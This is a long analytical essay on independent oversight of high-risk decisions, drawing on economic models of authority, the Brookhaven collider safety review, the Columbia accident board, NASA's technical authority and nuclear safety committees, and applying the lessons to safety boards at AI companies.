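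The model complicates the argument from accountability, because in 56% of cases the person who answers for the decision has accepted someone else's judgment without being able to assess it. Aghion and Tirole noted growing support among legal specialists for making liability reflect real as well as formal authority. Courts would then hold company directors more liable if they were involved in fewer activities, presumably because such directors have time to find out what is going on.

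The model also applies to candour if the roles are reversed, so that the committee has an approval right and is the principal, and the project's managers are the agent. If the managers share information that makes the committee's investigation easier, the committee is more likely to reach its own view and overrule them. They gain by sharing only if the committee's favourite option would, on average, give them a fraction of the benefit they would get from their own favourite that exceeds their probability of being informed. Managers who are informed 80% of the time would therefore help only a committee whose choices gave them, on average, more than 80% of that benefit.

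In the basic model, managers always gain from a better-informed committee if it can only advise, because it may find an answer when they have none and can never overrule them. Aghion and Tirole doubted that this result would hold in more realistic versions. They also found that people may communicate more with a superior who can overrule them, if the two sides' aims are close enough.

So the model supports the argument from candour where managers and the committee want different things, but managers in that position are also the most likely to reject the committee's advice. Where the two sides largely agree, an approval right should reduce candour only slightly.

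### When doing nothing means going ahead

Aghion and Tirole assumed that an uninformed principal does nothing, because a project picked at random could be disastrous. This assumption fits a laboratory, where an experiment doesn't start unless someone starts it. It fits a company less well if the company has announced a launch date, booked the computing power and told its customers, because the release then goes ahead unless somebody intervenes.

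With E at 0.3 and e at 0.8, there is a 14% chance that neither the director nor the committee understands the risk. In the original model these cases are harmless, but if the default is to release, the release goes ahead without either of them understanding the risk.

The 56% is also in doubt. The director in the model defers to the committee because the alternative is a blind choice that looks worse than doing nothing. A director who expects to profit from a release has a more attractive alternative. Suppose a safe release would earn the company 10 units and a harmful one would cost it 30. The committee objects, and the director, without having studied the matter, thinks the objection is correct with probability p. Releasing is then worth 10(1 − p) − 30p to the company, which is positive whenever p is below 0.25. A director who thinks that four out of five objections are false alarms will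 therefore release every time, and the committee will have no real authority even though it is as well informed as before.

The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. If a harmful release would do 300 units of harm to the company and the public combined, the director should accept the objection whenever p is above about 0.03. When p is between 0.03 and 0.25, a director who cares only about the company will reject advice that the public would want them to follow.

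Deadlines strengthen whoever makes the proposal. Aghion and Tirole showed that the more urgent a decision is, the less a principal investigates and the more likely they are to approve the proposal. A deadline therefore helps the safety committee if it drafted the plan, but in a company preparing a launch, the product team is more likely to have done so.

A careful director can restore the model's original default by refusing to release anything until someone produces evidence that rules out the worst outcome. Aghion and Tirole noted that even an uninformed principal can refuse in this way, as long as the principal can verify the evidence. The safety committee then only has to show that the evidence is missing, though this arrangement depends on the director wanting to be stopped.

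### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 the director of Brookhaven National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, asked a panel of physicists whether the laboratory's new collider might destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which was about to start, would send gold nuclei around a 2.4-mile ring at almost the speed of light and smash them together to recreate the matter that filled the universe just after the Big Bang.

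In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) traced the public alarm to an article about the collider in *Scientific American*. Readers worried about black holes wrote in, and the magazine asked the physicist Frank Wilczek to reply. Wilczek ruled out black holes but brought up strangelets, hypothetical specks of an exotic form of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched. He called such a disaster "not plausible", but the press took an interest anyway.

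Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, appointed a committee of four: Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek, whom Johnson called the "inadvertent rabble-rouser" in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). The Department of Energy helped fund the research of all four. Jaffe told a student newspaper that Marburger was in "a very difficult position", because ignoring an absurd question would make the laboratory look careless, but appointing a panel would make the question look serious.

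The committee's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), quotes Marburger's charge, in which he asked for a single comprehensive report on the arguments about the safety of each disaster scenario. In it, he did not ask the committee how small a risk would be acceptable or assign anyone to argue that the machine was dangerous.

The panel considered three scenarios. It dismissed black holes because gravity in the collisions would be too weak by a factor of at least 10²². It also dismissed the idea that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have collided with one another at higher energies throughout the history of the universe without causing this.

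Strangelets took more work to assess. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough to do harm, the collider to be able to make such lumps, and the lumps to have a negative charge so that they attracted atomic nuclei. The panel thought each of these unlikely. For a check that relied less on theory, it used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Over five billion years, the Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei from space and iron in its surface. The collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If that were enough to make one dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have produced about 10¹⁷ of them.

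The panel acknowledged a weakness in this comparison. A strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it came to rest, whereas one made by two beams meeting head-on could be almost still. In a parallel study, three physicists associated with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had assumed that the fast strangelets would break up. They looked instead at collisions in deep space, where slow strangelets would drift into stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare, if they exist at all.

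Busza and colleagues concluded that evidence, theory or both firmly excluded all three disasters, and they saw no reason to delay the collider. It began experiments in 2000.

Marburger got expert advice within months and published it, which allowed other scientists to find its mistakes. But the case can't show whether an adviser can stop anything, because the panel recommended what the laboratory already wanted to do.

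### Who should have been on the panel

Richard Posner, a judge who wrote a book on catastrophic risks, objected to the panel's membership. Johnson reported Posner as saying that each member either planned to take part in the collider's research or wanted its results for his own theoretical work. Posner argued that career concerns can sway scientists' judgment where the science is uncertain, and that scientists can be overconfident like anyone else.

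Calogero proposed a different procedure, in which a "blue team" would assess the experiment as objectively as it could and a "red team" would try in earnest to prove it dangerous. The teams would then compare their findings. He thought both the Brookhaven and the CERN-linked studies had been blue-team work. He also wanted laboratories to commission such studies before they had spent so much on a machine that cancelling it became unthinkable.

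His complaint was about candour, which is supposed to be an adviser's strength. Most of the colleagues he spoke to seemed more worried about public relations than about presenting the facts with complete objectivity. The advisers may have been frank with Marburger, but they also wrote the report for an anxious public, and people who write to reassure tend to leave out their doubts.

Even so, Calogero was not seriously worried about the collider, since the experts unanimously thought it safe. He wanted better advice without taking the decision away from the laboratories, and in CERN's case he clearly preferred its own leadership to decide.

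### What risk is acceptable

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, made the most detailed criticism. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) set aside the theoretical case against strangelets and asked what the evidence from space could prove by itself. The panel had written that, even under some less favourable assumptions, the Moon's survival left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent calculated that, under one set of these assumptions, the evidence showed only that the chance of destroying the Earth was no more than about 1 in 10,000.

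Kent suggested in a note he added in 2015 that the panel may have made a slip in its reasoning about probability. Under those assumptions, if the collider were certain to cause a disaster, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets would have formed and survived on the Moon. The Moon would almost certainly be gone, so its survival looks very reassuring. But a safety case has to exclude small chances as well as large ones. If the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the Moon would have faced about one dangerous strangelet on average and had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

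Kent then converted the limits into expected deaths by multiplying each probability by a world population of six billion. The CERN-linked study had put the risk over ten years at no more than 1 in 50 million, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. The panel had by then tightened its weakest limit to 1 in 100,000, which gives up to 60,000.

These figures are upper limits on the risk. Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero, and would be if current theory was right. He asked whether the limits alone were reassuring. He doubted that the government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad.

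Proposals for how low the limit should be differed by many orders of magnitude. Kent started from British rules on radioactive waste, which he read as ruling out more than a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. Scaled up to the whole population, this allows a yearly extinction risk of about 10⁻¹⁵, and counting future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²². Calogero started from the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth, about 10⁻⁸ a year, and would have accepted a man-made risk of 10⁻¹². Kent was unconvinced by comparisons with asteroids, because a natural danger doesn't normally justify imposing an avoidable one. Posner wanted to weigh the risk against the benefits. He thought that if the research only satisfied scientists' curiosity, even a slight risk of catastrophe was a compelling reason to stop funding it.

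Calogero's limit is a thousand times looser than Kent's stricter reading of existing policy, and ten billion times looser than the figure Kent reached when he included future generations. Learning more about strangelets would not settle which of them is right, because that depends on how much risk people will accept for the sake of knowledge and on who gets to accept it for them. Kent objected to leaving this to whichever scientists a laboratory's managers chose to consult. He wanted society to agree on limits in advance, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

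### How the physicists replied

The panel accepted part of the criticism. In a revised version of May 2000, Busza and colleagues recalculated their limits, dropped the word "comfortable" and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. They also admitted that the argument from exploding stars had a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to cause harm in a laboratory but decay long before it drifted into a star.

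They did not change their conclusion. They said that only assumptions which "bend, if not break, the laws of physics" could defeat the evidence from space, and that basic physics ruled out the danger anyway. Kent had not disputed the second point, and said in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) that the gaps he had found did not affect the theoretical arguments. But he thought a case based on theory alone was different from the one the public had heard.

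Alvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the CERN-linked study, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit on the risk by the world's population. But this is ordinary risk analysis, and it is sound as long as the result is treated as an upper limit rather than an estimate. The physicists were probably right about strangelets, but Kent was right that they had misjudged what their numbers could show about safety.

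The correction had little effect on the laboratory. Kent understood that the government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the original report. As far as he knew, Brookhaven neither sought a new authorisation nor publicised the revised argument, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the first version. The panel had no continuing role once it had answered its question. Johnson found that by 2016 Brookhaven had, without a new safety assessment, extended the programme beyond its planned ten years, upgraded the machine to produce many times more collisions and used it to collide uranium.

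No outside body was likely to step in. The Department of Energy largely regulates its own safety. Walter Wagner, one of the magazine's worried readers, sued in San Francisco and New York, but neither case led a court to examine whether the risk was acceptable.

### CERN adds reviewers

CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), raised the same fears because it would also smash heavy nuclei together, at about 30 times the energy of Brookhaven's. The CERN-linked study had considered its own limits inadequate for these experiments and suggested further work, Kent noted. CERN's director-general appointed a committee to look into them. Frightened people telephoned the laboratory in tears before the machine started in September 2008, according to Cartlidge (2010) in *Law and the end of the world*.

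For its 2008 review, CERN had an LHC Safety Assessment Group write the report and then had other scientists check it. The group's main argument was again about cosmic rays. According to CERN's *Safety of the LHC*, nature has already produced as many collisions on Earth over billions of years as about a million LHC experiments would, and the planet still exists.

According to Gizmodo, a CERN committee of 20 external scientists and the executive committee of the American Physical Society's Division of Particles and Fields both reviewed and endorsed the report. This was an improvement on Brookhaven, where critics had to find the mistakes after publication. Outside reviewers can catch a bad calculation before a director relies on it.

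The reviewers were still scientists checking the work of other scientists, and the American division represents researchers who were looking forward to the LHC's results. Such reviewers can judge whether an argument about cosmic rays is sound, but they have no special standing to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Their endorsement also did not create a red team or give anyone outside CERN the power to delay the LHC.

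### What to use an adviser for

An adviser is well suited to technical questions that evidence can settle, especially early, when changes are cheap and the decision-maker wants to know the answer. The laboratory's board could tell the director whether the sticking valve matters and which test would show this. Members with a stake in the experiment can help, provided someone without a stake checks their reasoning.

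When the people at risk are outside the organisation, someone who answers to them should set the limit on acceptable risk before the review begins, rather than leaving it to the advisers. The advisers can then judge whether the evidence meets that limit, a narrower task that others can check. Without a limit, a panel is likely to call its own result comfortable, as Brookhaven's did at first.

Relying on an adviser for news that the decision-maker would prefer to keep quiet is also risky. Calogero described a French national committee on major risks, which President Mitterrand created with the power to choose its own topics and publish without permission. The committee examined a plan to run a high-speed railway close to a nuclear power station. Soon afterwards, a single line in a budget bill abolished the committee. The government gave no explanation, and Calogero could only suspect that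 the railway was the reason.

Advice is weakest when it is the last check before an experiment that will go ahead unless someone objects. A mandate can strengthen that check without giving the board a veto. It can require the director to receive the board's advice and answer it in writing before the experiment starts, and to seek new advice whenever the machine or its use changes substantially. A late or missing report would then delay the experiment, but the director could still reject a clear warning in writing and start the next day.

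## The case for a body that stands outside as a check

The case for an external check begins with a conflict of interest. A laboratory director facing a Friday deadline may be honest and able, but the deadline will be much easier to meet if a suspect valve turns out to be harmless. The director can make the wrong decision without hiding anything, by questioning the evidence of danger harder than the evidence of safety.

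An adviser the director picks is likely to share this bias. People tend to trust the judgment of those who think like them, so a director who sincerely wants good advice may still appoint a like-minded panel. Panel members who hope for another term also have a reason to save their objections for the clearest cases.

The laboratory's neighbours have a different problem, because they cannot tell an honest panel's approval from a compliant one's. Suppose that ten in every hundred proposed experiments are dangerous. An honest panel approves the ninety safe ones and, by mistake, two dangerous ones, so about 2% of the experiments it approves are dangerous. A compliant panel approves everything, so 10% of the experiments it approves are dangerous. Neighbours who think either kind of panel equally likely should put the risk of an approved experiment at about 6%, even if their panel is in fact honest.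 They would have more reason to believe a panel that answered to someone other than the director, which would also help an honest director.

### How the Columbia investigators became independent

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and broken through the front edge of the left wing, and the hole let in superheated air as the shuttle returned to Earth.

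About 90 minutes after losing contact with the shuttle Columbia, NASA activated an investigating board under a plan dating from the loss of Challenger in 1986. NASA's Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, chose Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, as chair. Six members came from military and transport safety posts outside NASA, and one ran a NASA research centre.

NASA wrote the board's charter, which required its members to act "in accordance with direction from the NASA Administrator". Sixteen members of the House quoted those words in a letter to President Bush on 6 February, which appears in SpaceRef's *Gordon Urges President To Broaden Shuttle Investigation Team* (2003). They also complained that the board's support staff were all senior NASA officials. They preferred a body like the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger accident. Apart from administrative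 staff, none of the commission's fifty or so employees came from NASA.

NASA revised the charter the same day. Bart Gordon, the senior Democrat on the House space subcommittee, found eight remaining defects, listed in SpaceRef's *Gordon Says Columbia Commission Changes Short of Goal* (2003). For example, NASA employees would still draft the final report, and the board would still submit it to O'Keefe.

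The criticism came from both parties. At a joint hearing on 12 February, transcribed in U.S. Congress' *Space Shuttle Columbia* (2003), the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, Sherwood Boehlert, accepted that O'Keefe and Gehman sincerely intended the board to be independent, but wanted the charter to match their promises before any dispute arose. Senator Byron Dorgan asked for a presidential commission, arguing that an agency could not investigate itself very effectively. O'Keefe replied that NASA had chosen speed. The Challenger commission had taken perhaps three or four weeks to get fully under way, while Gehman's board met the day after the accident.

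SpaceNews reported that O'Keefe promised to make any change Gehman needed and amended the charter again that day. He signed the final version on 18 February. The board's members had also been asking for changes. In their first week they decided that the charter did not adequately protect their independence, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Investigation* (2003), an appendix to the final report. The table draws on that appendix, on Fox News' *Rules Governing Columbia Investigative Board Changed to Reflect Independence From NASA* and on the text in SpaceRef's *Space Shuttle Accident Investigation Board Charter Amended* (2003).

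| Subject | What critics objected to | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | NASA's policies applied to the board | The board adopted its own |
| Members | Most held their seats because of their government posts | The chair could appoint others |
| Staff | NASA employees supported the board | The board had its own staff, and final authority over NASA staff who helped it |
| Final report | NASA employees would draft it for the Administrator | The board wrote it and released it to everyone at once |
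| Other information | NASA's policies governed its release | The board decided what to release |

The board added five members, including a Nobel laureate in physics and the former astronaut Sally Ride, bringing the total to 13. It also won changes that went beyond the charter. Gehman asked O'Keefe to remove the senior shuttle managers who had worked on Columbia's flight from the investigation. By early March, officials with no part in the flight were leading NASA's support teams, as O'Keefe (2003) told Gehman in a letter. NASA's head of safety and its chief engineer, who had helped set up the board as non-voting participants, returned to their normal jobs. The board also stopped keeping its records in a NASA-owned database and had the Justice Department set up another.

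NASA's inspector general observed the Columbia Accident Investigation Board at work. SpaceNews (2003) reported that he concluded in August that the board's original charter could have hindered an independent investigation, but that the board had worked without undue influence from NASA. As the agency's internal watchdog, he is not an ideal judge of this, but the board's findings support him. It blamed the management of the shuttle programme as much as the foam, when a board that wanted to please NASA could have blamed only the foam.

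So a body can become independent of the organisation that created it without a new statute. But O'Keefe had little freedom to refuse. Congress controlled NASA's budget and was starting its own investigation, and some members were asking the President to take over. If Gehman had resigned in protest, few people would have believed NASA's account of the accident. A company that sets up a safety board before anything has gone wrong faces much less pressure to give up power.

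The board also needed its independence for only seven months, and used it to publish findings, not to stop launches. An organisation may tolerate such a board more easily than a permanent body that can cancel its plans.

### Why NASA's own safety staff were a poor check

NASA's safety staff attended the meetings that discussed the foam during Columbia's flight, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that they had been largely silent. The board attributed much of their weakness to how their work was funded. The shuttle programme paid for most of the safety work done on its behalf, and its budget affected how much safety it could "buy" from NASA's centres. The programme's managers were therefore helping to pay the people who oversaw them. According to the board, this arrangement meant that cost and schedule pressures could "easily and unintentionally" influence discussions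 of safety.

In testimony published as SpaceRef's *Hearing on the Space Shuttle Columbia Investigation* (2003), Gehman told a Senate committee in May 2003 that a safety official sat next to the decision-maker but had too little money and too few analysts to build a case. Engineers expect data, and Gehman said these officials could not arrive with "18 inches worth of documentation". NASA's engineering department also looked independent on paper, but the programme funded three-quarters of its 600 engineers.

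Some officials also had to check their own work. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at important points in the safety process. Before each launch, he ran a review for headquarters that included an independent assessment of his own activities.

The same weakness affected the engineers who worried about the wing. They asked for pictures of it while Columbia was in orbit, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The board thought NASA had reversed the burden of proof, since managers of a dangerous operation should have to show that it is safe.

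The silence had causes besides funding. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, so managers treated it as a maintenance problem. Junior staff were also reluctant to speak up in front of senior managers. A separately funded safety office might have made the same mistake about foam, but it could have paid for tests of the wing's strength, as the board later did.

Earlier reviewers had given NASA similar warnings. The Rogers Commission called for an independent safety office in 1986. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. It suggested central funding, but NASA never introduced it. Another team found in 1999 that the safety organisation was still not independent enough.

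The board also looked at organisations that separated these roles. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks launches for the US Air Force, had helped cut the failure rate of those launches to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The launch comparison is suggestive evidence at best, because military and commercial launches may differ in their rockets, budgets and tolerance for delay.

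### The independent technical authority

The board recommended that NASA create an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, and nobody else could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

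The power to define an anomaly may matter as much as the power over launches. Once managers had classified foam strikes as a maintenance issue, they had little reason to investigate them urgently. Under the board's proposal, someone without a launch schedule to meet would decide how to classify them.

The new authority would be independent of the shuttle programme but not of NASA. The programme's manager could not overrule it, but both would answer to the Administrator. It would therefore be an external check only on the manager, and would help more if schedule pressure fell mainly on the manager than if it fell on the Administrator.

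In January 2004 the Return to Flight Task Group (2004), which NASA had set up to judge its progress, reported that the Independent Technical Authority was still at the planning stage. By June 2005 NASA had placed the authority in its Chief Engineer's office. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) found that this met the intent of the recommendation, because the shuttle programme no longer controlled the technical requirements.

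Seven of the group's 25 members were less satisfied with the wider effort, in which the old pressure had persisted despite the new authority. In a minority opinion reported in Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005), they wrote that NASA had set unrealistic deadlines and cut technical corners to meet them.

NASA later changed the scheme. Its *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three authorities, for engineering, safety, and health, made up of individuals with delegated powers at different levels of the agency. NASA presents this as a way to implement the board's recommendation, but it spreads the work more widely than the single body the board had in mind. An individual with the right to object also still needs the money and analysts that Gehman found missing.

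### What Yoshino and Lemos ask of AI companies

In July 2026 two members of the Oversight Board, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, proposed minimum requirements for independent bodies at AI companies. They were responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for legislation and stronger self-governance. They agreed that legislation was necessary but thought it would always lag behind the technology.

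Their main requirements each block a way for a company to weaken its overseers:

- Irrevocable funding prevents the company from punishing an unwelcome decision by withholding money.
- Members serve fixed, staggered terms, so the company cannot wait for a single date when it can replace them all.
- Nobody can remove a member except for cause, such as misconduct.
- The body publishes its decisions and its reasons, which lets outsiders criticise them and compare one case with the next.
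- The mandate separates binding decisions from recommendations, and the company must respond publicly to both. A company therefore cannot treat an inconvenient ruling as mere advice.

They also want members from around the world, a defined remit with a duty to act, and standards that the company cannot change when they become inconvenient. They applied these tests to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and found it innovative but much too secretive, partly because its governing agreement is not public.

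The Columbia board was independent in practice, though it would have failed several of these tests. Its members had no fixed terms and it could not bind NASA, but it had a single task and Congress's attention throughout. A standing board may have to refuse a release years after the public has stopped watching. Its members will then need written protection from removal, which the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee lack under the agreement with California.

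Yoshino and Lemos say openly that they are arguing from their own institution, the Oversight Board. Their list largely describes the board, and their evidence is its record of rulings on Meta. Serving on it has shown them how a company behaves towards its overseers, but it also gives them a reason to want other companies to copy the model. They call the board a work in progress. One difficulty is funding, since an irrevocable payment does not oblige Meta to make another.

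The Oversight Board model also fits social media better than AI in that Meta can restore a post when the board overrules its removal, while a company may be unable to undo the harm from releasing a dangerous AI system. An AI safety board therefore needs advance notice of a release and access to the test results, but the list of minimum requirements includes neither. The Columbia board's amended charter was stronger on access because it required every part of NASA to provide any records the board requested.

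### Ignorance and concealment

Outsiders usually know less than the people whose work they check. The Columbia board made up for this with more than a hundred staff, its own tests and over 600 formal requests to NASA, but its investigation took nearly seven months. A director who must decide by Friday cannot wait that long. A permanent body can learn much of what it needs in advance. The Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical staff, who followed each launch system from its design requirements to a post-flight review. Outside expertise on that scale is possible, but it needs funding.

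Inside knowledge also has limits. The engineers who assessed the damage to Columbia relied on a computer model, but the foam that hit the shuttle was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. An outsider could have asked whether the model applied without knowing more about foam than the engineers did. If the people who want to go ahead have to supply the evidence, an outside body mainly needs enough expertise to notice what is missing.

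Concealment is a harder problem, because a veto gives the technician a reason to keep quiet about the valve. The Columbia board encouraged witnesses to talk by keeping their statements confidential and not putting them under oath. Gehman told the senators that he wanted to hear suspicions that people could not prove and would never volunteer in public. A board with a veto could make the same promise to protect the technician from being fired, but the technician's colleagues would still lose a month of work if the board acted on the warning.

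Taking away a safety body's veto does not guarantee that staff will speak openly, though. NASA's safety staff could not easily stop anything, and people still kept their worries from those in charge. Engineers emailed one another about the foam, but their emails never reached the mission's managers. Some engineers simulated a landing with damaged tyres "after hours" because they did not want to raise the matter officially. An outside body should therefore have the right to inspect records and question staff, so that it does not depend on people volunteering information.

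### Divided responsibility

Adding a second body to a decision can make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Senator John McCain raised this at the May hearing, complaining that after a series of disasters officials had said that everyone was responsible, "so therefore no one is responsible". O'Keefe answered that two named officials sign the certificate that a shuttle is ready to fly. Gehman agreed that everyone knew who they were, but said replacing them would achieve little because their successors would get the same poor advice.

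Senator John Sununu pointed out that officials who expect to take the blame have a strong incentive to improve the advice they get. Gehman accepted this, although he did not think it was his board's job to assign blame. NASA's experience suggests that the incentive is not enough by itself, since its officials also signed by name before Columbia.

The board proposed making the shuttle programme responsible for cost and schedule, and the technical authority responsible for standards and any exceptions to them. If a shuttle flew with a known defect, investigators could then see who had allowed it. Gehman wondered whether seeking clear responsibility had contributed to the problem. After Challenger, reformers had recommended a stricter and more unified chain of command, which may have left fewer people in a position to disagree.

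Separating the questions has a drawback, because a technical authority with no responsibility for the schedule has little reason to care about delay and may demand more tests indefinitely. Someone above both sides can settle such disputes, but that person will then feel the pressure that the authority was created to resist.

### Capture

An overseer may come to serve the organisation it oversees, a problem political scientists call capture. Critics saw possible signs of this in the Columbia board. NASA had hired the board's five civilian members as employees, which kept it outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act and its requirement for open meetings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shuttle Accident Board Erodes Open Meeting Law* (2003) drew attention to the arrangement in May, citing the *Orlando Sentinel*.

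The board gave two main reasons in its report. Federal employees have legal protection if someone sues them over their work, and the board was investigating a large contractor. Its members were also working as full-time investigators and could not give formal notice of every discussion. These are reasonable explanations, and the board held public hearings and frequent press briefings, but the arrangement put its members on the payroll of the agency they were investigating.

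Outside scrutiny made it less likely that NASA would capture the board. Except where confidential testimony was involved, the inspector general could attend any proceeding and congressional staff could use the board's files. NASA would have had to win over all of them to control the result.

Capture can also happen gradually, through familiarity. The board worried that quality inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center, who worked within the division they inspected, would grow too close to it. Fixed terms limit this risk but also remove people who have learned the job. The Navy's nuclear programme instead keeps its director for at least eight years to preserve knowledge.

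An overseer can also lose its influence without being captured. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the 1967 fire that killed three Apollo astronauts. The panel is statutory, but NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* gives it the job of advising the Administrator and Congress. In April 2002 its chair, Richard Blomberg, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. At the hearing after the Columbia accident in 2003, Senator John McCain quoted the panel's warning that the budget was too small even to maintain the existing level of safety. NASA Administrator Sean O'Keefe replied by quoting the panel's assurance that safety had not yet been compromised. Later that year, after Congress and the Columbia board had criticised the panel's lack of influence, all nine members resigned, FlightGlobal reported.

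## Can there be a real check without a statute?

The Columbia board became independent without a new law, but under pressure from Congress that few companies face when they set up a safety board. Sceptics therefore say that every board without a statute is ultimately advisory, because the company can withdraw any power it grants. Others reply that companies often bind themselves by signing contracts, issuing shares with special rights, putting assets into trusts and making public statements that a regulator can later hold against them. A safety board's powers can rest on any of these.

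### What a promise not to overrule is worth

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the sceptics' premise that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, and argues that formal authority therefore stays at the top of an organisation. The boss in its model can let a subordinate decide but can always take that right back, whereas the principal in Aghion and Tirole's earlier model could give it up permanently.

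The boss can still promise to accept the subordinate's decisions, and may keep the promise to be believed next time. Economists call this a relational contract, an agreement that no court enforces but both sides keep because the relationship is worth more to them than what they would gain by breaking it. In the model, the boss benefits from being believed because subordinates who expect to always be overruled put less work into their proposals. A safety committee would likewise investigate less carefully if it expected the chief executive to ignore its findings.

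Now and then the committee will decide something that costs the company money. Let G be what the company would gain by overruling it, V the value of being believed in each later period, and r the rate at which the company discounts the future. The promise holds as long as

G ≤ V / r

In a hypothetical AI company, the safety committee can delay releases only because the chief executive has promised to accept its decisions. The promise is worth $50 million a quarter to the company because it attracts cautious customers and engineers it would otherwise lose. At a discount rate of 5% a quarter, that steady benefit is worth $1 billion today ($50 million ÷ 0.05). The chief executive therefore accepts a delay that would cost $300 million. But if a delay would cost $1.5 billion, the company is $500 million better off breaking the promise and losing its credibility, so the chief executive overrules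 the committee.

The committee therefore has real authority over decisions that cost the company little and none over those that cost it the most. This limit matters because a company's most capable model is likely to be both its most profitable and its most dangerous. Members who know roughly where the limit lies may also stop asking for delays beyond it. If a company has granted every request, its committee may be powerful or may only have asked for what it knew it could get. Not For Private Gain reported that Zico Kolter testified that nobody pushed back when OpenAI's SSC used its authority to delay models. But the public doesn't know when or why the committee asked for its two formal delays, or what they cost the company.

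The $1 billion figure also depends on the company's reputation mattering indefinitely. Suppose it has a 10% chance each quarter of ceasing to matter, perhaps because a rival has won the market or a buyer has taken over the company. The value of being believed then falls to $300 million, and the chief executive has nothing to lose by refusing even the cheaper delay. People who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years have particular reason to worry about this, since they may not expect today's customers and competitors to matter for long.

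Secrecy weakens the promise in a similar way, so the same promise gives more power to a committee that can publish its refusals. If outsiders have only a one in five chance of learning that the chief executive overruled the committee, the expected loss of credibility falls from $1 billion to $200 million.

Baker and colleagues also found that the boss's information affects the temptation to break a promise. Suppose half the committee's delays cost $300 million and half cost $1.5 billion. A chief executive who knows the cost of each delay will refuse the expensive half, but one who knows only the average, $900 million, will accept them all. In practice, a company about to launch a product will almost always have a sales forecast, so ignorance is a weak safeguard. But the finding suggests that a committee should settle its tests and thresholds with management early, before anyone knows what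 a particular delay would cost.

In the model, a boss can give up a decision for good only by selling the part of the firm that makes it. The new owner then controls the decision, and the old boss has no right to overturn it. A company can't realistically sell its safety committee, but it can give the committee's powers to a separate organisation.

### What statutes gave the nuclear committees

The history of American nuclear safety gives some idea of what a statute adds. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted civilian reactors. It had created an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, made up of outside scientists and engineers, to review their safety. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a type that can produce more nuclear fuel than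 it uses, and engineers had little experience running one. In June the committee told the Commission that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public.

The Commission kept the committee's report to itself. In August it issued a construction permit, on condition that the companies resolve the safety questions before starting the reactor. The committee's doubts became public because Commissioner Thomas Murray told Congress about them.

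Congress responded in 1957 by making the committee a statutory body. The Commission could no longer abolish it, had to send it every application for a power reactor, and had to make its reports public, except for secret material. But the Commission still appointed the members and could license a reactor they thought unsafe, as long as it did so in public.

The Fermi reactor did have an accident in October 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The committee had asked for more evidence and had not predicted a blockage, so the accident doesn't show that the committee was right to object. The case is better evidence about the effect of secrecy, because the Commission could reject the advice with few consequences as long as nobody outside knew about it.

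The government's nuclear weapons plants stayed outside this licensing system, and the Department of Energy largely judged their safety itself. In the late 1980s the department set up an advisory committee on nuclear safety under John Ahearne, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. However frank its members were, they reported to the Secretary of Energy, and the department could end the committee.

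Congress wanted something more durable, and in 1988 it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. They can inspect the plants, hold hearings and compel witnesses to testify, but they cannot close a plant or order a repair. They can only make recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject, normally within 45 days. If the Secretary rejects a recommendation and the board reaffirms it, the Secretary must make a final decision and explain it to Congress.

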